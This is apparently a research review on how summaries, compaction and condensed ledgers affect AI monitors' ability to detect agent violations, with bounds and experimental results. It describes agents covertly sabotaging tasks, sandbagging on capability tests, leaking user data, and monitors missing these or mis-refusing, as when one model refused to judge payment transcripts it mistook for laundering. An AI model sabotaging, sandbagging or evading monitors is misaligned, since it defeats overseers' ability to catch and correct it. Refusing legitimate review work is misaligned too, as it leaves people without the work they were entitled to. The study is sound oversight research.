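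Compaction summaries are written for the agent, which needs to know what to do next, while a monitor's summaries are written for a reviewer, who needs to know whether the agent did anything wrong. A monitor told to look for broken rules may give those rules much higher priority, so its summaries could omit them less often. But if the monitor reads only the agent's current working memory, and compaction has dropped a rule from it, the monitor can't see that the agent is breaking that rule.

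### Does the position of a fact matter?

Another possible explanation is that models overlook facts in the middle of long texts. *ARC* (2025) found this pattern in summaries of long legal cases, which drew more on the beginning and end than on the middle, but the effect was weaker in a second collection of documents. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that models without special training also under-used evidence from the middle of documents, whereas most of the reference summaries drew evenly on all parts.

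*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), however, found minimal position effects when small and medium-sized models summarised sets of news articles. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the document containing an answer at different points among 20 documents. The smallest model's accuracy varied by 8 percentage points on average, but GPT-5.2's varied by only about 2. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

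That last test was easier in one respect, because the model was given a question that specified which fact to look for. Without a question, a summariser could read every part of a transcript equally well and still omit the important line. Wang and colleagues found that most of the summarisers they tested on compaction kept an instruction better when it came near the end of the text, close to the request for a summary, but this did not hold for transcripts of tool-using agents. Position may therefore contribute to some losses, but relevance explains them better.

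### A pilot with buried risks

A small pilot from 2026, available only as a forum draft, tested whether a risk mentioned in a report is lost when one model summarises the report and another checks the summary. Its author wrote six status reports about subjects such as security, finance and healthcare software. Each report was positive overall but mentioned one serious problem in passing. In one, engineers had switched off a content safety filter for a test and never switched it back on. The models recognised each problem as urgent when they saw only the line describing it.

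A model summarised each report, and a monitor then answered a neutral question about whether anything needed urgent attention. The risk counted as recovered only if the monitor named the specific danger as urgent. After one summary with a plain instruction to summarise, the monitor recovered the risk 38.1% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 61.9% with GPT-4o. Recovery was 100% for both models when the instruction also asked the summariser to note anything needing attention. When the instruction was instead to preserve every detail that could matter for a decision, recovery was 95.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with GPT-4o.

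This supports the relevance explanation. The models could identify the risks, so they did not omit them for lack of understanding. Lack of space was not the main cause either, because summaries of the same length included the risks when the instruction changed. Even the least compressed summaries kept trivial details while omitting the risk.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarised three of the reports repeatedly, each time from the previous summary, with limits of 70, 45, 30 and finally 20 words. The table gives the share of the monitor's answers that recovered the risk.

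| Summariser and instruction | Original report | 1 summary | 2 summaries | 3 summaries | 4 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 100% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to note risks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to note risks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

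GPT-4o-mini's failures were nearly all omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the risk more often, but in one case it understated the risk instead of omitting it. A company had moved its database to a new server, but the nightly backup job still copied the old one, so the new data had no backup. The text still contained this fact after two summaries, but the monitor labelled it low urgency and added that it was not immediately critical if the old server kept running. This reassurance was not in the report, and it was false because the new data was unprotected whether or not the old server kept running.

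In this case the summary had preserved the crucial detail, and the monitor introduced the error. After four summaries, the text mentioned only a lack of automated backups, and the monitor advised fixing the problem within days. The lost detail had probably contributed to that mistake. A test that only checked whether the monitor still mentioned backups would have passed both answers.

The pilot is weak evidence for any particular rate. The author wrote the reports by hand instead of using agent transcripts, tested older models, ran each condition only a few times and had a single person score the answers. The false reassurance appeared with one model on one report. GPT-4o-mini recovered 38.1% of the risks after one summary in the six-report test but 80% in the three-report test, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reports. The draft is also inconsistent, because it gives nine answers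 per point in the repeated test, and nine answers cannot produce shares of 80%, 40% or 25%. The evidence that the instruction had an effect is more convincing, because the effect was large and the author compared the same reports under both instructions.

### What repeated summaries add

In practice, oversight involves repeated summarising. Anthropic's hierarchical method summarises summaries, and an agent on a long task may compact its own history many times. Each new summary can contain only what the previous one kept, unless the summariser goes back to the transcript. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a fact present in its source, the fact would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving four summaries.

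Salle and colleagues measured how many of three rules against cheating were missing from agents' summaries during long programming tasks. On average, the agents dropped 0.92 rules in the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The loss slowed after the first summary, which dropped 31% of the rules. If each later summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules, only about 3% would have survived ten summaries, but 36% did. Differences between models and tasks probably explain part of this, since a model that restates a rule once is likely to do so again. These figures suggest that in a chain of only two or three summaries, the first deserves the closest checking.

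Distortions can also build up over repeated rewrites. In the study by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that errors accumulated in chains of translations, and were often worse when the chains were longer or involved more languages or models. Neither study used agent transcripts.

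Compaction can also distort a rule instead of dropping it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) checked agents' summaries for statements about permission that contradicted the record. In one case, a person had rejected an action, but the agent's summary said the action required approval. An agent that reads this might ask again, or might treat a later, vaguer message as approval. Only a small share of summaries contained such contradictions. The agents had not been instructed to mislead anyone, and deliberate distortion is a separate problem.

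### Would asking for risks solve the problem?

In the pilot, adding one phrase to the instruction raised recovery to 100%. Developers should use such instructions, as Anthropic already did for its computer use summaries. But the pilot was a favourable test, because it used risks that the models recognised as urgent from a single line. Every report also contained a risk, so the pilot could not measure how often the same instruction would lead a summariser to flag harmless details. A reviewer with 575 summaries to read would gain little if each listed several possible concerns.

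Larger studies show that asking a model to keep something does not always work. Salle and colleagues used a compaction prompt that explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the agents' summaries dropped many of them. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed at users' standing instructions, which helped, but the summaries of long chats still kept fewer than 40% of them. In Belem and colleagues' tests, a set of instructions that included one to preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of rewrites still changed it. Peters and Chin-Yee even found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

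Wang and colleagues had much more success when the summariser no longer decided which instructions to keep. They gave a small model each of the user's messages separately, had it copy any standing instruction into a list, and attached the list to the summary. This kept between 90% and 95% of the instructions. The small model only had to decide whether each message contained an instruction, not weigh that instruction against everything else in a long run. The same approach could give a reviewer the user's original rules alongside any summary, but someone would have to know in advance which kind of fact to save.

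Some facts matter only in combination. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a test folder, and 300 steps later makes that folder public so that a colleague can see a chart. Neither step looks like a risk alone. A summariser that reads the whole run might connect them, but a system that summarises each part separately could do so only if both summaries kept the folder's name. A summariser told to note risks would have no reason to keep the name in either one. The pilot did not test this, because each of its risks was recognisable from a single line.

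Other facts become important only after someone has written the summary. Suppose a company bans agents in June from sending documents to an outside translation service, and wants to know which agents did so in May. The service was allowed in May, so even a careful summariser would have had no reason to mention it. "The agent translated the contracts" would have been a good summary at the time, but it doesn't show whether the agent used the service. A ledger that records every action and its target is more likely to show this, although ledgers lose facts too. Without that record, the company has to go back to the transcripts.

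## How much can a reader recover once detail is gone?

A reviewer who works only from summaries can't recover every fact the summariser dropped. A short mathematical argument gives an upper limit on how well such a reviewer can do, and the limit is the same for any person or AI model, however capable.

### Scoring a reader

Suppose a reader gets one record of each run, either the transcript or a summary, and must flag the run as a violation or clear it. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here. In the imaginary company, where 100 of 10,000 daily runs contain a violation, someone who cleared every run without reading the records would be right 99% of the time.

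Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the reader flags (recall) and the share of harmless runs that the reader clears. A reader that clears every run scores 0% on violations and 100% on harmless runs, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The company's monitor, with 80% recall and false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, scores (80% + 95%) ÷ 2 = 87.5%.

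A reader can score well only if violating runs leave different records from harmless ones. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference. For example, every summary of a clean-up job might use one of three wordings.

| Summary | Share of violating runs | Share of harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Deleted backups without asking" | 30% | 0% |
| "Removed old backups" | 50% | 20% |
| "Freed disk space" | 20% | 80% |

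The TV is the largest amount by which any group of summaries' share among violating runs exceeds its share among harmless runs. Here that group is the two wordings that mention backups, which cover 80% of violating runs and 20% of harmless ones, so the TV is 0.60. A TV of 0 means both kinds of run produce the same summaries equally often, and a TV of 1 means they never produce the same summary.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses TV to calculate the best score that any reader of a single record can reach:

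balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

To prove this, let F be the set of records that the reader flags. Write P₁(F) for the share of violating runs whose records are in F, and P₀(F) for the share of harmless runs. Recall is P₁(F), and the reader clears 1 − P₀(F) of the harmless runs, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(F) + 1 − P₀(F)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(F) − P₀(F)]

By definition, P₁(F) − P₀(F) can't exceed the TV, which gives the bound. A reader who sometimes decides by tossing a coin is averaging over several choices of F, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The reader reaches the bound by flagging exactly the records that are more common among violating runs. In the table, flagging both wordings that mention backups gives a score of 0.80.

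The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges. The proof also shows that recall minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV). If a company's summaries have a TV of 0.30 and it tolerates false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, its reviewers can catch at most 35% of violations. In practice, nobody can calculate the TV of real transcripts, because they almost never repeat word for word. The score of the best available reader gives only a lower bound on the TV.

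### Why summarising can't raise the limit

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that summarising a record can't increase the TV. A person with the transcripts could match any score achieved from summaries by summarising the transcripts in the same way and applying the same rule. The best reader of transcripts therefore does at least as well as the best reader of summaries. The same argument applies when a model summarises summaries, as in Anthropic's hierarchical method.

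The theorem assumes that the summariser works only from what it is given, so the limit can rise again if a later summariser goes back to the transcript. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that passed on rules they had worked out for themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and this loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the record rather than from an earlier summary.

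A summariser with outside information about a run can distinguish it from others whose transcripts look the same, for example by finding an email in which a manager approved a deletion. General knowledge doesn't raise the limit on what a reader can recover, because an ideal reader would already have it, but it could help an actual reviewer a great deal. For example, a summariser might know that an obscure command turns off logging and explain this in plain words.

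A summary's length is a poor guide to its TV. A few hundred tokens can preserve the full TV of a huge transcript if they include the facts that separate violations from harmless runs, but omitting one number can reduce the TV to zero. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents behave when evidence is missing, includes a pair of cases with the same request for a $42,800 payment, which is over the permitted limit in one case and under it in the other. If a summary omitted the limit, even an ideal reader could only guess which payment was forbidden.

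A missing qualifier can also change a monitor's decision. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), three small monitors approved almost no risky requests before summarising and 57% to 81% of them after it, when the warning "unverified" had often been removed.

### When a summary still helps

Suppose a command appears in 80% of violating runs and in no clean ones, and nothing else separates the two. The TV of the transcripts is 0.80, so a perfect reader who flags every transcript with the command reaches ½ + ½(0.80) = 0.90. If the summariser keeps the command 40% of the time and otherwise leaves no hint of it, the command appears in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of the summaries of violating runs, and the limit falls to 0.66.

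Few people read long transcripts perfectly. A hurried reviewer who spots the command in 30% of the full transcripts that contain it would catch 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of violations and score 0.62. The same reviewer might do better with the summaries, which are short enough to read carefully.

| Record | Share of visible commands that the reader notices | Violations caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
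| Transcript | 100% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Summary | 100% | 32% | 0.66 |
| Transcript | 30% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Summary | 60% | 19% | 0.60 |

In this example, the summaries help the hurried reviewer only if they notice the command in more than 75% of the summaries that include it, because 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. A summary that loses information can therefore still help a hurried reader, but only if closer attention to what remains outweighs the loss of detail.

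Reading time strengthens the case for summaries. In a day, one person at the imaginary company can read either about five full transcripts or the summaries of all 575 flagged runs. If the example's percentages hold for those runs, a careful reader of the summaries would find about 26 of the 80 violations, but the summaries would contain no sign of the other 54. Five transcripts chosen at random would contain fewer than one violation on average.

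### Three sources of error

A low score doesn't show whether the record or the reader is at fault. Xu splits the gap between a reader's score and 100% into what the record can't show, what the reader doesn't know to look for, and what the reader fails to use. Let B be the reader's balanced accuracy. Let K be the largest difference between violating and harmless runs that the reader could find using only rules the reader knows enough to apply. K can't exceed the TV. Then

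1 − B = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − K) + (½ + ½K − B)

Suppose the telltale command in the example is an ordinary deletion command in half of the cases and an obscure command that turns off logging in the other half. Each appears in 16% of the summaries of violating runs. A reviewer recognises only the deletion command, and notices it in three quarters of the summaries that include it. This reviewer catches 12% of violations, raises no false alarms and scores 0.56, which leaves a gap of 0.44.

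| Source of the gap | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The summary doesn't show the difference | ½(1 − 0.32) | 0.34 |
| The reviewer doesn't know to look for the logging command | ½(0.32 − 0.16) | 0.08 |
| The reviewer overlooks some deletion commands | ½ + ½(0.16) − 0.56 | 0.02 |

With better training and closer attention, reviewers could recover at most 0.10 of this gap. Of the 0.34 that the summary doesn't show, 0.24 is lost in summarising, and reviewers could recover it only from a better summary or the transcript. The remaining 0.10 is missing from the transcripts too, because one in five violating runs never contained the command.

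Whether a reader lacked knowledge or used it poorly is partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide which rules the reader could have been expected to apply. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. A monitor can misinterpret the reasoning, or interpret it correctly and still misjudge whether the output is a violation. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem at present, because current models have little ability to hide meaning in innocent-looking text.

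They also prove that a chain of thought can carry information about a model's output without helping a monitor detect a particular violation. The same can be true of a summary, such as an account of the server clean-up that omits the instruction to ask first.

### Tests on nine monitors

Xu tested how much of the available evidence AI monitors use. The monitors saw full exchanges rather than summaries, and their task was to catch data leaks between users of a shared AI service. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor must decide whether the detail came from another user's data and, if so, block the answer.

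Xu found a bias in an earlier hand-written set of exchanges, so Xu generated new ones by a random procedure that made the TV exactly known. For a TV of 0, the procedure drew two values from the same pool and randomly chose which one belonged to the user, so a leaked address looked just like a correct one. For a TV of 1, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

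Nine monitors, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 50% when the total variation distance (TV) was 0, which is the best possible result. When the TV was 1, they averaged 60.9%, although a 20-line program that checked each value against a list for the requested field scored 100%. Xu also tested seven of the models with an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, which raised their average at a TV of 1 from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no real difference when the TV was 0, as the bound requires.

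Most of the gap therefore came from poor use of information that the monitors already had. They could recognise an implausible address, but often only when the instructions told them to check for one. Another test isolated the effect of missing information by making every leaked value one particular member of the correct pool. A reader who knew which member it was could have caught every leak. The monitors had no way to identify it, and they averaged 49.8%.

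All nine models are much weaker than the monitors companies use now, and the exchanges were short and artificial. Xu found no relationship between a model's capability and its score, but a sample of nine would reveal only a strong one. Adding one sentence also changed the results so much that different wording might have changed them further.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from longer runs in which agents used tools. The researchers' fixed rules for forbidden actions caught 27 safety violations in runs by five agents. An AI judge running on Gemini 3 Flash missed 12 of the 27, even though it had the full transcripts and the code that defined the rules. When the researchers also gave it the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. In a larger comparison of 14 agents, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

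More detail did not help this judge, because it was already failing to apply a rule to the detail it had. The comparison favours fixed rules because it covers only violations that a rule can detect, so it doesn't show that rules would do better where someone has to interpret an instruction or judge whether an action was reasonable.

### Violations that require a comparison

Even a perfect account of one run is not enough to establish some violations. Suppose an agent scores 40% on a test of dangerous skills. It may have done its best or it may have been sandbagging, and both could produce the same transcript. The run counts as sandbagging if the agent would have scored higher had it believed that a high score had no consequences. Demonstrating this from behaviour requires comparing at least two runs.

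Leaks between users have the same structure, because the question is whether the assistant's answer would have changed if another user's data had been different. Computer scientists call the requirement that the answer stay the same a 2-safety hyperproperty, because showing a violation takes two executions.

A single run may contain useful evidence even when it can't prove a violation. For example, an agent might write in its chain of thought that it intends to fail. Hall and Thompson's models caught about 80% of sandbagging from individual transcripts, so the TV of those transcripts must have been well above 0.

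Xu tested what a second run adds in exchanges where a single run gave no clue. The second run repeated the user's request after the other user's data changed. Xu also told some monitors to block the answer if the stated value differed between the two runs. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, using an imagined second run |
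| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help the monitors. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. A real second run gave them the missing information, but they used it much better when they had a rule.

When monitors saw a single exchange, Xu also let them answer that they could not verify it, which was the only correct answer. They did so in just 12.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean exchanges. If newer monitors behave the same way, a reviewer can't assume that a confident verdict means the record contained enough evidence to support it.

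Comparing runs is not a general solution either. When Xu applied the method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, monitors averaged 83.9% but ranged individually from 50% to 100%. AI systems also word their answers differently each time, so someone must decide which differences matter. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges.

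A reviewer can compare a fact across two summaries only if both keep it. In a case of suspected sandbagging, that fact might be what the agent was told about the consequences of the test. If each summary independently has a 40% chance of keeping the fact, both will keep it only 16% of the time.

The reviewer could ask for new runs, but repeating a task that takes an agent many hours takes far longer than repeating a request for an address. Agents' results also vary by chance, so one repeat may not be enough. Xu shows that the number of repeats needed to detect a difference in behaviour grows with the inverse square of its size, so a difference half as large takes about four times as many. A system that recognises the repeats as tests could also behave well during them, and the reviewer would then learn nothing from the comparison about how it behaves at other times.

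## When is a condensed record enough, and when must the transcript be read?

A reader who uses long transcripts poorly may judge better from a shorter record, and in 2026 several groups measured how often this happens with AI readers. Condensing is easiest when the model writing the record knows what the reader will want to find out.

### Records written for a known question

In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) had AI models monitor agents that tried to sabotage their tasks without detection. The monitors often performed better with less information. The researchers therefore had one monitor copy out the relevant excerpts and another score only those excerpts. In one set of programming tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best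 method. In other settings, it was better than or competitive with the alternatives.

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how monitors handle longer transcripts. They took runs in which an agent pays a user's debts to friends, from the SHADE-Arena test collection, and padded them with harmless searches of emails and files. Some versions also contained a violation, such as spending from a budget that the user had ruled out. Monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 5. Once the transcripts exceeded 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmful and harmless versions almost the same average rating. When one model first wrote a ledger of the relevant facts and another judged only the ledger, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

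In some runs the agent split one large payment into several small ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of these transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens because it mistook the request for one to help launder money. Asking for a ledger of events avoided the refusals, but the ledger's neutral wording sometimes made the payments look routine, and the second model then rated them as less suspicious.

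Run length affects some monitors more than others. Xu lengthened runs from 2 to 64 turns in the tests where monitors could compare two runs. Two of the seven monitors fell from nearly perfect on short runs to barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short runs did not predict the drop.

Yang and colleagues gave the ledger writer different instructions for each kind of violation. A model would therefore have to reread every transcript to answer a new question, such as which agents had used the translation service in the earlier example.

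### One ledger for many policies

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues tested whether a general record could avoid this. A writer model produced each record, called a ledger, without seeing any policy, and was told to record facts without judging them. A reader model then checked the ledger alone against one policy at a time, and returned a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Both models were Gemma 4 12B, a small open model with 12 billion parameters.

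The study used 900 transcripts. Of these, 300 were SHADE-Arena runs of assistant tasks such as managing email and booking travel, and in half of them the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. The other 600 were customer-service runs: 300 from τ-bench, for airlines and shops, and 300 from its successor, τ²-bench, for a phone company. The median transcript length was about 28,000 tokens for SHADE-Arena and under 4,000 for customer service.

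Some policies forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others forbid the same actions in plain words, without naming the agent's tools. A third kind combines several facts, such as a policy that forbids email to anyone whose address does not appear in the user's messages. Scripts worked out the correct answers from the tool results, so the answers did not depend on a model's output.

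The researchers compared two forms of ledger. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including the actions that changed something, the user's explicit constraints and a count of operations. The narrative ledger describes each action in prose, in order, with its targets, amounts and outcome.

They scored the reader by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two violations score 8 and 5, and three harmless transcripts score 6, 2 and 1, the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUC does not depend on the threshold for raising a flag, so it measures how well a reader ranks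 transcripts rather than how many violations the reader would catch in practice.

### Where the ledger matched or beat the transcript

The table gives the average AUC for each set of policies. The 31B model is a larger version of Gemma 4.

| Policy set | 12B with narrative ledger | 12B with transcript | 31B with transcript | Is the ledger's lead over the 12B transcript reader significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
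| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | No |
| SHADE-Arena, plain words | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 | No |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | Yes |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | Yes |
| τ-bench, plain words | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 | Yes |
| τ-bench, several facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | No |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 | No |
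| τ²-bench, plain words | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 | Yes |

The 12B reader did at least as well with the narrative ledger as with the transcript on all eight sets, and significantly better on four. The other four results do not prove that the two records are equally good. On single actions in SHADE-Arena, the scores were almost identical, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.071 to +0.062 when the researchers allowed for the small number of tasks. The ledger could therefore be noticeably worse or better. Before replacing transcripts with ledgers, a company would need to decide how large a loss it can accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

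The 12B model with ledgers beat the 31B model with transcripts on the SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts. Most of this lead came from one of the four policies, the ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, where the 12B model scored 0.840 and the 31B model scored 0.630. Averaged over the other three policies, the scores were 0.757 and 0.741. The larger model did better with transcripts on the corresponding τ-bench policies, which required counting orders and adding up payments.

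A monitor with an AUC of 0.777 still misses many violations. With thresholds set on separate data to allow false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the SHADE-Arena policies that combine facts. The 31B transcript reader caught 45%, and the 12B transcript reader only 6%.

The gains came from better use of facts that the transcripts also contained. When the 12B model had to list the relevant actions in the transcript before deciding, there was no significant difference between transcripts and ledgers on the three sets tested, excluding unfinished answers. The transcript reader was also more sensitive to how policies were worded. When policies left out tool names, its score on τ²-bench fell from 0.971 to 0.816, while the ledger reader's scores changed by less than 0.02 on every collection. Ledgers describe actions in ordinary language,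 which probably makes the actions easier to match to policies written the same way.

A stronger reader might gain less from a ledger. In a separate test on synthetic bank transfers, 12B and 31B models read the same ledgers, and switching from transcripts to ledgers helped the 12B model more. The policy experiments used only small models as readers, with no human readers. They also left out SHADE-Arena transcripts longer than about 65,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about runs that last for days.

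### What the savings depend on

Writing a narrative ledger for a SHADE-Arena transcript takes about 31,900 tokens, nearly all of them for reading the transcript. Each check of the ledger then takes about 2,100 tokens, compared with 30,000 for a check of the transcript. Including the tokens for writing the ledger, a single check takes slightly more tokens with a ledger than without, but two or more take fewer. Eight checks take about 49,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without.

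Ledgers save less when transcripts are short. Seven checks of a τ-bench transcript take about 14,000 tokens with a ledger and 30,000 without. The saving can also disappear when a company already knows all its policies. In a test with ten policies for a calendar agent, a model that checked all ten in one reading of the transcript was about as accurate as one using a ledger and used a similar number of tokens. Ledgers are therefore most useful when policies are added one at a time, as happens after an incident or a rule change.

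### Ten purchases in one line

In one run, an agent made ten purchases. The structured ledger recorded all ten in a single line and left out the amount. The line is accurate, and it would be enough to enforce a ban on purchases or a limit of five purchases, but not a limit of $100 per purchase, because ten purchases at $20 and ten at $200 would produce the same line. A narrative ledger of the same run recorded the amount with its purchase.

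Nagarajan and colleagues measured this kind of loss in 611 successful actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledgers kept that detail with its action in 71% of cases. The structured ledgers did so in 30%, or 57% when the writer had received extra training on ledgers written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Most failures occurred where the writer had reduced repeated actions to a count.

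A condensed record has to keep each detail with the action it belongs to. The untrained writer's structured ledgers mentioned 40% of the details somewhere, but a reader can't use an amount without knowing which purchase it was for.

A good AUC can hide this problem. The structured ledger scored 0.969 on a SHADE-Arena policy that limits total payments to $100, slightly more than the narrative ledger, despite dropping so many amounts. Of the 31 transcripts with a payment tool, 28 broke the limit, so a reader could score well by treating any payment as suspicious. A more direct test of the amounts used pairs of policies with limits one cent above and one cent below the largest total in a transcript. The reader got both policies right in all five pairs with narrative ledgers, but in only three with structured ones. Five pairs are too few to estimate a rate.

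The structured ledgers were useful mainly because of their list of actions. When the researchers removed it from the trained writers' ledgers, AUC on single-action policies fell from 0.901 to 0.685. Removing the opening summary of the run made no meaningful difference. A concise factual summary was also a poor substitute for a ledger. On the same policies, the untrained writer's summaries gave an AUC of 0.743, compared with 0.882 for its narrative ledgers.

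Neither form reliably records the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. The structured form has a section for the user's constraints, but the trained writers almost never filled it in. Writers of the narrative ledger are not explicitly told to include the user's request, so in the server clean-up, a ledger might list every deleted folder but omit the instruction to ask first.

### Evidence that ledgers missed

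In a test of hidden sabotage, ledgers fell furthest short of transcripts on 159 runs in which agents used a computer directly. With one policy describing the attacks, the 12B reader scored 0.770 from narrative ledgers and 0.896 from transcripts. Most of each transcript was file contents and command output, and the evidence was often there rather than in the action names. An entry such as "edited the staff spreadsheet" would not show that the agent had falsified a salary.

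Nagarajan and colleagues looked at 20 attacks that the reader caught from the transcript but missed from the structured ledger. In eight cases, the ledger lacked the evidence. In six, the evidence was present but the reader overlooked it, including a hidden file of credentials that the ledger described as unrelated to the task. The remaining six had other causes, such as a false figure that the ledger recorded as the user's requirement. Better ledgers would prevent only some of these misses.

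Ledgers also did badly on two policies that depend on what an agent sent and why. One forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else, and the other forbade transactions or data sharing the user had not requested. The 12B reader averaged 0.559 with narrative ledgers, little better than guessing, and 0.685 with transcripts. The ledger reader gave 36 of the 43 privacy violations the lowest possible suspicion score. A record that an agent emailed a clinic doesn't show whether the email contained someone's medical details. Even the transcript scores were modest, so these policies need a more capable reader as well as the full text.

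In the phone-company runs, customers could also change settings themselves. By an approximate count, 237 of the 300 narrative ledgers recorded a customer's action but did not identify who took it. One policy forbade the agent from turning on roaming. In 14 harmless runs, the ledger mentioned the customer's change to roaming without attributing it to the customer, and the ledger reader wrongly flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 harmless runs. The 31B transcript reader flagged none of the 14.

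A reviewer who saw only the average score of 0.979 for that set of policies would not expect this failure. Before relying on ledgers, a company needs to check the errors for each policy, especially where several people or agents use the same tools.

### Why adding the full log can make matters worse

Giving the reader both the ledger and the full log of actions and results raised AUC from 0.770 to 0.878 on computer use. However, it lowered AUC from 0.777 to 0.691 on the SHADE-Arena policies that combine facts, and from 0.920 to 0.789 on the plain-language policies in τ-bench.

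The reader still had the whole ledger, so the log must have made it harder to use. A SHADE-Arena ledger has about 2,000 tokens, while the combined record has about 31,000. The ledger's position explains part of the loss. AUC rose to 0.740 and 0.854 when the log came first and the ledger last, close to where the model answers. The ledger alone still scored higher both times, although the difference on SHADE-Arena was not quite significant. Extra text is more likely to help when it contains evidence that the ledger lacks, as in the computer-use runs.

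Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, got better results by adding a condensed record to the transcript. They trained a model to compress a whole run into 16 vectors (lists of numbers). A second model reads the transcript followed by these vectors, which help it find the important parts. Hong and colleagues decided against judging from the vectors alone because compression discards local details. On one collection of agent runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for ordinary training on the same task. The gains were larger on two other collections.

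The method's advantage over its rivals was largest on long inputs. As conversations grew to more than 8,000 words, its success rate on a safety test fell only from about 79% to 76%. Hong and colleagues compared it with the method in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), which keeps a running record of security-relevant facts as the agent works and discards the rest. That method's success rate fell from about 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a running record may lose weak early clues, because the model has to choose what to keep before the run ends. A ledger written after the run avoids this problem.

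However, TRACE does not reduce the reading load, because the second model still reads the entire transcript. It could improve the flags that reach a reviewer, but it can't replace the written record the reviewer needs, because people can't read the vectors.

### When a script does better

For some questions, a company does not need a model to write the record. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a list made by a script with fixed rules. For every tool call, the script recorded the tool's name and any email addresses, amounts, file paths, dates and similar details it could recognise. A 12B model then checked this list against the policies.

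On single actions in τ-bench, the list scored 0.963 and the narrative ledger 0.938. Seven checks took about 3,000 tokens per transcript with the list and 14,000 with the ledger. The τ-bench scores favour the list, because in half of the transcripts the script that writes it could read details of tool calls that the ledger writer never saw. On τ²-bench the ledger writer did see those details, and the list still scored higher, at 0.994 to 0.979. The script records repeated actions separately, so ten purchases produce ten entries as long as the list has room for them.

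The list can only include what the log records. SHADE-Arena logs record the names of the tools but not the details the agent gave them, and on these logs the list scored 0.802 on single actions, against 0.882 for the narrative ledger. The list also leaves out the user's messages. On the policy against emailing people the user had not mentioned, it scored 0.480, which is no better than guessing.

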